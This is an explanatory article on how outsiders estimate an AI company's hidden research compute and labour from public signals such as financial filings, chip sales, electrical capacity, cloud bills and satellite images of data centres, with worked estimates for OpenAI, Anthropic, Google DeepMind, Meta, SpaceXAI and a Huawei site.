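# Estimating a company's hidden AI research effort from public signals

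## What counts as AI research effort, and what companies disclose

AI research effort is the computing power and labour that a company puts into developing artificial intelligence, as opposed to serving customers with it. Few AI companies publish a figure for it. Outsiders estimate it from things that companies cannot easily hide, such as capital spending, chip purchases, electricity use, hiring, publications and patents. Forecasters use these estimates to judge how quickly AI may improve. Governments could use them to check whether companies keep to a limit on AI research, if they ever agree on one.

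### The two inputs

Research compute is the computing power a company uses to run experiments, generate training data and train models, including models it never releases. It includes more than the final training run, which produces the released version of a model. Most inference, which means running a finished model, serves customers and does not count as research effort. Inference does count when a company runs a model for its own researchers or to produce training data.

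Labour means the researchers and engineers who develop AI. Increasingly, it also includes AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing code, with little supervision. Companies now give agents work that only employees used to do, so headcount alone understates labour. Companies record the cost of agents as computing, so an analyst who also counts it as labour counts the same money twice.

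### Level, growth and intensity

The level of research effort is the amount in a given period. Analysts express it in dollars or in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the hardware's rated performance. Growth is the change in that amount over time. Research intensity is research effort as a share of revenue, total spending or total compute, and the figure means little unless the analyst specifies which.

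The research group Epoch AI compiled the spending of three AI developers, and the shares below follow from its figures.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| As a share of total expenses | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| As a share of compute spending | 60% | 79% | 95% |
| As a multiple of revenue | 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.8 |

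Z.ai spent about $366 million on research compute at a full-year rate, roughly an eleventh of Anthropic's level. Yet Z.ai ranks first on all three measures of intensity, and Anthropic ranks last. The numbers also differ in quality. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, published theirs in prospectuses, the documents companies file before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI took Anthropic's from press reports of the company's projections and calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative. Anthropic has since filed a prospectus.

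Ranking companies by growth can produce yet another order. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at four times a year and OpenAI's at three times. These rates don't show which company spends more, and because they include inference, they don't show how fast research spending grew.

Official statisticians usually measure research spending as a share of sales. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the US agency that measures research spending, reports in *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* that research and development (R&D) came to 5.1% of domestic sales in 2023 among companies that performed or funded it. The share for semiconductor makers was 25.8%. Anthropic's research compute alone, excluding researchers' pay, came to 91% of its revenue in 2025. For a young company,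 such a ratio reflects sales as much as research, and it falls as sales rise even if the company cuts nothing.

### What company accounts contain

US accounting rules require a company to disclose the total R&D cost it expenses each year. *Amazon Doesn't Believe in Research and Development Spending*, a 2018 Bloomberg article by Justin Fox, sets out the definition, which dates from 1974. R&D is work aimed at a new product, service, process or technique, or at a "significant improvement" to an existing one. Routine or periodic alterations do not count, even when they improve the product. This boundary is hard to place for an AI company, because retraining a model on fresh data or tuning it to answer more cheaply could fall on either side.

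The rules call for one total, with no separate line for AI or computing power. Timing also distorts the total. A company charges salaries and rented computing to R&D expense in the year it uses them. It treats chips and buildings it owns as capital expenditure (capex), and only their yearly depreciation enters R&D expense. Suppose one company spends $1 billion renting computing for research, while another spends $1 billion on chips for research and depreciates them evenly over five years. The first reports $1 billion of R&D expense that year, and the second reports $200 million.

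Some large companies publish no R&D line, and Amazon is the best-known case. Its accounts had a line for "product development" until the late 1990s, when it folded research into "technology and content", now called "technology and infrastructure". That line came to $108.5 billion in 2025. It covers the pay of research staff, but also the upkeep of the online stores, the servers and data centres behind Amazon's cloud business, and the development of a satellite network.

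In September 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, began pressing Amazon to state its R&D costs. Amazon's controller, Shelley Reynolds, replied that the same teams built new features and maintained old ones, so the company could not easily separate the two kinds of work. The SEC (2018) then asked whether Amazon could estimate the costs and, if not, why not. It also pointed out that R&D costs "have some future benefit not characteristic of a typical expense", so investors might care about them. Amazon answered that it had consulted its investor relations staff and reviewed three years of earnings calls, and that the figure was not material to investors. Bloomberg recounts that the SEC closed its review in March 2018 without getting the number.

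Amazon's argument has some merit, since software companies do mix research with maintenance. But the company has at least a rough idea of its R&D spending, even though its accounts do not report the amount. In a March 2025 letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren defending tax deductions for research, Amazon (2025) put the figure at "tens of billions of dollars each year".

Such blanks are common, and many of the companies that leave them do research. *Missing R&D* (Koh and Reeb, 2015) found that 10.5% of US companies that reported no R&D figure filed for and received patents, 14 times the rate among companies that reported zero R&D. The filings of these patenting companies resembled those of all but the top 5–10% of companies that report research spending. The patenting companies also became more likely to report R&D after they had to change auditor for reasons outside their control. A new auditor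 does not create research, so the earlier blanks must have come at least partly from a reporting choice. Because many companies protect their work by secrecy instead of patents, 10.5% is better read as a minimum for the share of non-reporting companies that do research.

In *Deleting Unreported Innovation*, Koh, Reeb and colleagues (2022) tested six ways of handling missing data on companies' innovation. Dropping the companies with missing values biased the results, and so did entering zero and marking the value as missing. They recommend multiple imputation, in which the analyst fills each blank several times with plausible values and uses the spread between the versions to show the uncertainty.

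### Official statistics on AI research

The US government collects data on AI research spending from individual companies through the yearly Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey, run by NCSES and the Census Bureau. The 2023 survey sampled 46,000 companies. According to NCSES, replies are mandatory and confidential. The public sees totals for the country, by industry and by company size.

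The AI R&D that companies report performing in the United States has risen fast. NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* gives $20.6 billion for 2020, and its 2021 and 2022 editions give $28.9 billion and $37.0 billion. For 2023, the two AI entries in NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference* add up to $64.8 billion, 75% more than in 2022. All of these figures are uncertain. NCSES flags each as more than half based on imputation and reweighting, the statistical adjustments it makes for companies that did not answer. Companies also decide for themselves which projects count as AI, so part of the 2023 increase may be relabelling.

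NCSES leaves a table cell blank when the figure might expose a single company. In 2022 about ten companies in electronic shopping and auctions performed AI research, and the table gives no amount for them. Outside researchers can apply to use individual survey replies inside secure federal data centres, under rules that protect the companies' identities.

The official totals are still useful for checking estimates of a single company's spending. About 40 companies with 25,000 or more employees performed $17.6 billion of AI R&D in 2022, an average of about $440 million each. An analyst who credits one of them with $15 billion for that year has to explain why the official total is too low or why the other companies did so little. One possible explanation is that R&D expense leaves out the purchase price of chips. The official data also arrive late. In November 2026, economists at the Federal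 Reserve Bank of St. Louis were still using 2023 data to describe corporate research, according to EconoTimes' *US businesses fund larger share of corporate research spending* (2026).

### Why companies hide effort, and why some exaggerate it

The most obvious reason for secrecy is competition. A rival who knew how a company divides its chips between research and customers could guess when its next model will arrive and how far it could cut prices. Companies also have reason to hide losses. MiniMax's expenses were about six times its revenue and Z.ai's nearly twelve times, and a private company can withhold such figures until it wants to sell shares. Companies subject to export controls on chips have reason to be vague about how many chips they own.

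Companies also have reasons to exaggerate their research effort, because investors, recruits and tax authorities may reward them for looking research-heavy. A company can do this less visibly by booking disputed chip-hours as research instead of customer service, which also raises its reported gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. The same company may exaggerate and conceal at once, for example by announcing a huge data centre without disclosing what share of it is used for research.

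Companies can overstate their R&D spending without meaning to. During the 2023 survey, some companies reviewed their own reporting and removed spending that did not meet the official definition of R&D. According to NCSES, this caused a "meaningful decrease" in the national total compared with what the old practices would have produced. The survey replies were confidential, so the companies had been applying the definition loosely rather than trying to impress anyone.

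### The signals and the basic calculation

Each public signal captures a different part of research effort, with its own delay and its own openings for distortion.

| Signal | What it measures | Typical delay | Who can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | R&D expense and capex for the whole company | One to three months | The company, through how it classifies costs |
| Prospectus | Several years of costs, sometimes with research compute separate | Appears once, before a share sale | The company, within limits set by auditors and securities law |
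| Chip sales and orders | Hardware that suppliers deliver | About a quarter | Suppliers and intermediaries that do not name the final user |
| Data centres and power | IT power: the electricity the computers can draw, without cooling and other overhead | Weeks; permits often come before the building | Developers that build under other names or announce more than they finish |
| Staff counts | People with research job titles | Weeks to months | Employees, who write their own profiles |
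| Job postings | Hiring plans | Days | The company, by advertising jobs it never fills |
| Publications | Research the company chooses to release | Months, or never | The company, by withholding work |
| Patents | Inventions the company wants to protect | About 18 months after filing | The company, by preferring secrecy or by filing in bulk |
| Official surveys | National and industry totals | About two years | Companies, through loose definitions |
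| Statements and leaks | Whatever the speaker selects | Days to months | Executives, investors and unnamed sources |

The rows are less independent than they look. For example, Epoch AI's chip sales database draws on financial reports and company disclosures, so an error in those reports can carry over into the chip count and make the two sources seem to confirm each other.

None of the signals is research effort itself. Each is a proxy, something observable that stands in for the quantity an analyst wants, and every estimate has the same basic form:

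estimate = proxy × conversion factor

The conversion factor is the assumed number that turns the proxy into the estimate, such as dollars per chip-hour. Epoch AI used the formula to estimate Anthropic's spending on inference in 2025, with revenue of $4.5 billion as the proxy. Press reports gave a gross margin of 40%, so the cost of serving customers was 60% of revenue. Multiplying revenue by a conversion factor of 0.6 gave an estimate of $2.7 billion. This assumes that the whole cost of serving customers is computing, although it normally includes other costs, such as customer support.

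An error in either number carries over in full to the result, so a conversion factor that is 20% too high makes the estimate 20% too high. The effect on the final answer depends on the question. If Anthropic's true margin had been 50%, inference would have cost $2.25 billion instead of $2.7 billion, a sixth less, but research compute as a share of all compute spending would have risen only from 60% to 65%. Many estimates need several conversions in a row. To get from a company's capex to its research compute, an analyst has to assume what fraction went on AI chips, how much computing power each dollar bought, and what share of that power the researchers used. The company's accounts usually include the capex but none of these three factors.

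## Estimating a company's total computing power

Research compute is a share of a company's total compute, so analysts usually estimate the total first. The total covers every functioning AI chip the company can use, owned or rented. It excludes chips that the company owns but rents out. Chips count in full even when they are idle.

Analysts can estimate the total in three ways. They can follow chips from the seller to the company that runs them, work out how many chips a known amount of electricity could power, or divide a company's cloud bill by the hourly price of renting a chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) applies these methods to five AI developers, with the following results for the end of 2025. The 90% interval is the range that Epoch AI considers 90% likely to contain the true value.

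| Developer | Total compute (H100e) | 90% interval | Upper end divided by lower end | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 | Electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind, Google's AI division | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 | Electrical capacity, as estimated by OpenAI |
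| Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 | Meta's chips and a guess at the division's share |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 1.3 | Known data centres and SpaceX's statements |

All five figures use rated speed, which for one H100 is 1,979 trillion low-precision (8-bit) operations per second. Real workloads run slower, by an amount that depends on the chip and the software.

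### From chip sales to chip owners

One method starts with the companies that design AI chips. Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, publishes its data centre revenue every quarter. Dividing that revenue by an average price per chip gives a rough count of chips sold. The database behind Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* also covers Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. By the end of 2025 the industry had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

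The next step is to divide the chips among their owners. Nvidia does not publish sales by customer, but it does say how much of its data centre revenue comes from its largest customers as a group. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership collects these statements. For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about 50% to "large cloud service providers", and for the quarter that ended in January 2026 it attributed slightly over 50% to "hyperscalers". Epoch AI takes the first phrase to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and the second to include Meta as well. Because Meta accounts for more than a tenth of the revenue, this reading implies that the combined share of the other four fell.

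To divide the group's share among its members, Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates. In late 2024 the research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia AI chips each company had bought that year:

| Buyer | Omdia's estimate of chips bought in 2024 | Share of Nvidia's revenue implied by Omdia | Share estimated by Bloomberg's analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 18% | 19% |
| Meta | 224,000 | 8.4% | 9.3% |
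| Amazon | 196,000 | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| Google | 169,000 | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 4.7% | no estimate |

Epoch AI used Omdia's counts only as relative sizes, scaling them so that the five buyers together made up 45% of Nvidia's revenue. The third column shows the results. The two sets of estimates agree closely, but they fit Meta's own plans less well. In January 2024 Meta said it would buy 340,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, during the year. Meta never said whether it carried out that plan, but if it did, Omdia's figure was about a third too low.

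Analysts had published no comparable breakdown for 2025, so Epoch AI adjusted the 2024 shares to fit other evidence. Meta's 2024 share was about 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. At that share, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capex in 2025, even though that capex was growing fast, presumably because of AI. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. It gave Oracle 7–8%, because Oracle's capex was half of Meta's but went mostly on computing equipment, since Oracle leases its buildings. All the shares had to add up to the totals that Nvidia reports. This limits the error for the group as a whole, but overestimating one buyer's share means underestimating the others' combined share, and vice versa.

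A chip that Nvidia has sold may still be in a warehouse or with the manufacturer that builds it into a server. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. Problems with a new product can lengthen the delay, as in early 2025, when overheating held up many racks of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for months. Because sales are growing so fast, the assumed delay has a large effect on the estimate of how many chips are running. According to Epoch AI, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips start work one quarter after their sale, and about 12 million if they start after two.

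Assuming the same delay for every chip creates a further error. Suppose two-thirds of all chips take a year to come into use and the rest are used immediately. An analyst who delays every chip by a year misses the third of the past year's chips that are already in use, and in a fast-growing market those chips make up a large part of the working stock.

### From owners to users: Google and Meta

Google and Meta own most of the chips they use, so the chip route suits them. But each company gives only part of its chips to its AI division, and neither discloses the share, so the estimates for their AI divisions have the widest intervals of the five.

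For Google, Epoch AI starts with 4.98 million H100e of chips owned at the end of 2025 and estimates that 69% of them were running, or about 3.42 million H100e. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine learning compute serves Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers and sells businesses access to DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. DeepMind's share of the whole is then

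0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

which comes to about 1.58 million H100e.

Epoch AI has reasons for both guesses, though not strong ones. The cloud half was around 2 million H100e. Gemini probably used less than 1 million of that, since Anthropic sells more AI to businesses than Google does and ran its models on less than 1 million. For the other half, the main evidence is a line in Google's accounts called "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.76 billion in 2025 and mostly covers shared AI research. The industry research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research alone took about 40% of all Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because training and research would then use four-fifths of the compute outside the cloud business, leaving little for consumer AI, search, advertising and maps.

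Meta is a simpler case of the same problem. It owned about 2.31 million H100e, of which about 1.72 million were running. Many of its chips run recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 guessed that recommenders used 50–60% of Meta's chips, and SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the chips Meta added that year to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI estimated the division's share at about 52%, with an interval from 33% to 81%, and called its own reasoning "vibe-sy". It then added a small amount of rented compute, bringing its estimate for the division to about 1 million H100e.

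Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its core business instead of generative AI, but generative AI could still have received most of the AI spending. Suppose 51% of capex went to the core business, including 30% that had nothing to do with AI. Recommenders would then account for the remaining 21% of capex in the core business, and generative AI would receive 49% of capex, or 70% of AI spending. With a larger core share, generative AI could have received less than half of AI spending.

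The missing shares add more uncertainty than the estimates of running chips. For both companies, the upper end of the interval for running chips is about 1.7 times the lower end, which is as precise as Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. The interval for DeepMind's share runs from 32% to 67%, a factor of 2.1, and the one for Meta's division spans a factor of 2.5. If Google published DeepMind's share, the uncertainty about DeepMind would fall to roughly the level for OpenAI, even if Google disclosed nothing more about its chips.

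### From megawatts to chips

OpenAI rents almost all of its chips, so tracing them from Nvidia to their owners leads to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave rather than to OpenAI. Electrical capacity is a more direct way to estimate its computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only leading AI developer to have disclosed its electrical capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

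The first step is to correct the disclosed figure. OpenAI rounded it to the nearest 0.1 GW, so the true number could be up to 50 megawatts (MW) higher or lower. A larger uncertainty is whether OpenAI meant IT power or whole-facility power, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts at about 1.3 times IT power. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power, for two reasons. Technology companies usually quote IT power, and reading the figure as facility power would give just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low. The second reason is weaker because it uses an expectation about the answer to choose the input. After these corrections, and a small upward one for possible errors in OpenAI's own count, the figure becomes 1,950 MW, with an interval from 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

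The next input is the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. Epoch AI's figures work out as follows:

| Chip | IT power per chip | Computing power per chip | Computing power per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper generation) | 1,453 watts | 1.00 H100e | about 690 H100e |
| GB200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,090 watts | 2.53 H100e | about 1,210 H100e |

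A capacity of 1,950 MW would have supported about 1.34 million H100e if OpenAI had used only H100s, or about 2.36 million if it had used only GB200s. OpenAI has not published its mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling about one quarter earlier. It also assumes that OpenAI kept its older chips, since cloud contracts typically last several years. This gives 1.74 million H100e, with an interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A longer delay between sale and use would lower the estimate, because fewer of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 would have been Blackwells.

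The estimate also depends on which chips count as OpenAI's. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, on chips that OpenAI does not control and probably did not include in its gigawatt figure. Epoch AI thinks that including them could add up to about 25%. Leaving them out makes sense for studying research effort, since OpenAI cannot move those chips from customers to researchers.

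### From cloud bills to chips

Spending offers another route for companies that rent. An analyst who knows how much a company spends on computing per year, and what it pays to use one H100e for an hour, can calculate

number of H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI used this formula for Anthropic at the end of 2024, when no one had published an estimate of Anthropic's electrical capacity. The news outlet The Information had reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. The annual rate at the end of 2024 was somewhere between these two totals. If spending had grown smoothly, it would have reached about $4 billion a year by then. Epoch AI thought that more of the growth came late in 2025, so it used a rate of about $3.6 billion. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, one H100e costs about $17,000 a year, which gives an estimate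 of 209,000 H100e, with an interval from 145,000 to 298,000.

The price is the least reliable input to this method, because it varies with the date, the chip and the contract. One-year rentals of an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 during 2024. By August 2025, three-year contracts cost about $1.30 per H100e-hour, whether the customer rented H100s or GB200s. In 2026 Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips. If they are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e, and Google will pay about $4.50 per H100e-hour. An analyst who saw only that bill and assumed $2 an hour would estimate that Google was renting 630,000 H100e, more than twice the 280,000 estimated above.

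Shortages can make spending rise faster than computing power. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense reached $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic blamed its lower profit margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost more than usual. Converting that quarter's bill into chips at the previous quarter's price would overstate the growth in Anthropic's chips.

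### OpenAI by two routes

For OpenAI, Epoch AI can compare power with spending, using press reports that the company's cloud bill was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025.

| Date | Estimate from power (H100e) | Estimate from spending (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

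The spending and power estimates for the end of 2025 differ by only 6%. This agreement is also evidence that OpenAI's 1.9 GW figure did not refer to facility power. If it did, the power estimate would be just over 1 million H100e, which is below the entire interval estimated from spending.

For the end of 2024, the spending estimate is about a third higher than the power estimate. Epoch AI trusts the power estimate more because OpenAI disclosed its capacity for that exact date, while the spending estimate requires inferring a rate at one moment from two yearly totals. If spending grew smoothly between the two totals, OpenAI was spending about $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024, which matches 506,000 H100e at about $2.30 an hour. If spending grew slowly at first and then jumped late in 2025, the rate at the end of 2024 would have been lower. The two estimates would agree at a rate of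 about $7.7 billion a year.

Price could also explain part of the gap. If OpenAI was spending $10.2 billion a year on 384,000 H100e, it was paying about $3 an hour for each. That is high for late 2024, but OpenAI may still have been bound by contracts from 2023, and its cloud bill may have included services other than chips. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because running 506,000 H100s would take about 735 MW, and OpenAI's rounded figure of 0.6 GW could have been 650 MW at most. The two intervals overlap widely, so a range of about 300,000 to 500,000 H100e fits the 2024 evidence better than either central estimate.

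### Anthropic and the rival's memo

The different methods of estimating computing power agree less well for Anthropic, and the evidence on its power capacity comes from a competitor. In a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity in 2025, compared with its own 1.9 GW. Quartz reported that OpenAI used the memo to argue that Anthropic was short of computing power, at a time when both companies were preparing to go public. Because the source was doubtful, Epoch AI treated anything from 1.0 to 1.9 GW as plausible.

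Anthropic's mix of chips also differs from OpenAI's, as it includes Nvidia chips, Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2, the version in use in 2025, accounted for about 52% of Anthropic's power use. One MW of Trainium2 provides about 754 H100e, compared with 977 for a mix of Nvidia and Google chips. The average for the whole fleet is about 865 H100e per MW. Epoch AI's central estimate of Anthropic's power is 1.38 GW, which implies 1.19 million H100e. Raising Trainium's share of power from 20% to 80% lowers this estimate by only 15%, so the exact share matters little.

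By contrast, Anthropic's reported cloud spending for 2025 was $6.8 billion, only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI lists several possible explanations for the discrepancy, and its other estimates allow a rough test of them.

Efficiency explains a little. Because Trainium2 does less computing per watt, Anthropic's 74% of OpenAI's power becomes 68% of its H100e.

Timing explains some more of the difference, because the power figures describe the end of 2025, the bills cover the whole year, and Anthropic grew faster than OpenAI. If both fleets grew smoothly from their estimated sizes at the end of 2024, Anthropic's averaged about 63% of the size of OpenAI's during 2025.

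Most of the rest would have to come from price. For Anthropic to pay 42% as much for 63% as many H100e, each H100e-hour would have to cost it about a third less. This is plausible, because Google and Amazon design their own chips and do not pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. But the calculation depends on the 2024 estimate for Anthropic, which comes from reported spending and an assumed price, so it shows only that the figures can be consistent.

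Two other possible explanations would widen the gap between capacity and spending. If a rival understated Anthropic's capacity to make it look short of compute, the true capacity is higher and the gap is larger. The second explanation is a difference in accounting. Anthropic pays for the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell access to its models, but OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models. A like-for-like comparison would therefore put Anthropic's spending below 42% of OpenAI's.

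Separate evidence supports a total of around 1 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. A second Amazon site in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, held about 200,000 H100e. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia and Google chips. The two campuses therefore set a minimum of roughly half a million H100e, which does not depend on the memo or the reported bills.

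### When capital expenditure misleads

Capex is the easiest figure to find, because public companies report it every quarter, but it records purchases, and the leading AI developers mostly rent their computing power. Anthropic, an extreme case, reported capex of $482 million in the first half of 2026 (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). Its compute and infrastructure expense for the same six months was $8.945 billion, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026).

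An estimate based only on Anthropic's capex would miss almost all of its computing power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the cost of one Google data centre in Nebraska at $9.0 billion for 199,000 H100e, or about $45,000 each. At that price, the $482 million of capex would buy fewer than 11,000 H100e, less than 1% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

The ratio between the two figures may soon change for reasons unrelated to the number of chips. Anthropic has started a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and other companies run the data centres. By June 30, 2026, it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). According to Anthropic's filing, a growing part of its investment in computing will take the form of capex and other commitments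 such as leases. Its capex could therefore multiply while its total compute grows no faster than before. The leases are a poor guide to current compute because they begin between 2026 and 2028.

Capex overstates the computing power that cloud companies use themselves, because much of it pays for chips that other companies use. Microsoft spent about $110 billion on capex in 2025 and Google about $90 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent part of what that bought. An analyst who adds Google's capex to Anthropic's cloud bill counts some of the same chips twice. Amazon's capex also includes warehouses for its online store. Microsoft's and Meta's figures are easier to interpret because both companies rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

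Meta's capex also omits the chips it rents, and it began signing large rental contracts in 2025. It is unclear how much Meta was renting at the end of that year, but CoreWeave's accounts give an upper limit for its contract with Meta, which was worth $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, two customers provided 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's revenue of about $2 billion, and no other customer provided more than 10%. Epoch AI identifies the two as Microsoft and OpenAI. If that is right, Meta was paying at most $200 million a quarter, about a third of the contract's full rate. Epoch AI therefore assumed that Meta was renting little at the end of 2025.

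Computing power can also move from one company to another without a new chip purchase. SpaceX owns two large data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and Epoch AI assumes that SpaceX's AI division used both in full until May 2026. SpaceX then agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The capex for Colossus stays in SpaceX's accounts, but much of the computing power now belongs in the estimate for Anthropic.

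### Satellite images and permits

When a company discloses neither its power nor its spending, analysts can look at its buildings. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on a data centre's roof indicates how much IT power the building can support. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies this method to a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips. The Epoch AI study shows each step from photograph to chip count.

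The site has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the north zone, one building had only three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and another had no visible cooling at all. AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones, so Cottier and Bye excluded the north zone. Four finished buildings in the other two zones had dense cooling equipment. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated that the four buildings could support 286 MW of IT power.

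The analysts then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some of the cooling fans had coloured ghosts because they moved while the satellite took the picture. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also lists parked cars as evidence for one building. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running by August 2026. For the fourth, the analysts relied on a local government notice that the building had passed its completion filing around September 23. They allowed three more months to install the servers and estimated that it would open in December.

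Finished buildings may be partly empty, so Epoch AI multiplies capacity by the reported share of racks in use in the area, about 76%, which gives 170 MW for the three working buildings. To estimate the number of chips, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the models it had been selling four months earlier. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. With each 910C rated at 0.76 H100e, the site has about 81,000 H100e, roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

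The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Its upper end is 3.9 times its lower end, a wider spread than for any of the five AI developers, because every step adds some error and Huawei discloses little that could correct it. The estimate implies that the site had taken about 11% of the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, a plausible share for one of the largest AI data centres in China. Power alone is not enough to estimate computing power, because the ratio between the two varies. Horinger gets about 480 H100e from each MW, roughly half as much as OpenAI's fleet, so applying OpenAI's ratio there would nearly double the estimate of Huawei's computing power at the site.

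Permits add details that photographs miss, and they often appear earlier. Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, draws about 691 MW. It used land-use maps, gas turbine permits and images of cooling equipment, as TechSpot reported. Epoch AI's US figures of this kind usually cover the whole facility, so the computers probably draw about 530 MW.

Other researchers cannot easily repeat this work. The Federation of American Scientists points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI publishes its general method but does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres by satellite, but it sells its model to companies instead of publishing it.

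Images and permits rarely show who uses the chips inside a data centre. Epoch AI can estimate the power, chips and construction cost of the Google data centre in Nebraska, but it labels Google DeepMind "speculative" as the user. Images and permits are most useful for estimating a company's total when it runs most of its chips at a few known sites. SpaceXAI did so in 2025, and its estimate has the narrowest interval of the five. OpenAI spread its chips across many sites, so data on any single campus is little help in estimating its total.

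## Separating research computing from customer use

A company's total compute is a poor guide to its research effort unless we know how much of it serves customers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about one and a half times as much computing power as Anthropic. If OpenAI gave half of its chips to research and Anthropic gave three-quarters, the two companies had nearly the same research compute. Satellite images and power figures cannot show the split, because the same chips can train a model one day and serve customers the next.

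Analysts can estimate research compute in two ways. They can estimate customer use and subtract it from the company's total compute, or they can add up the compute used to train the company's released models and scale up the sum to cover the rest of its research.

### Subtracting customer use

For a company whose compute bill and gross margin are known, the first method comes down to one line:

research share of compute spending = 1 − (1 − gross margin) × revenue ÷ compute spending

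With Epoch AI's 2025 figures for Anthropic (a 40% margin, $4.5 billion of revenue and $6.8 billion of compute spending), the formula gives the 60% share already mentioned.

Revenue is only a rough guide to how many chips a company uses to serve customers. Subscribers pay the same however much they use a model, and subscriptions brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Serving users who pay nothing also takes chips. Price changes affect revenue without changing the chips needed to serve the same requests. Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. An analyst who assumed a constant 85% margin would mistake that for a $90 million drop in the cost of serving customers.

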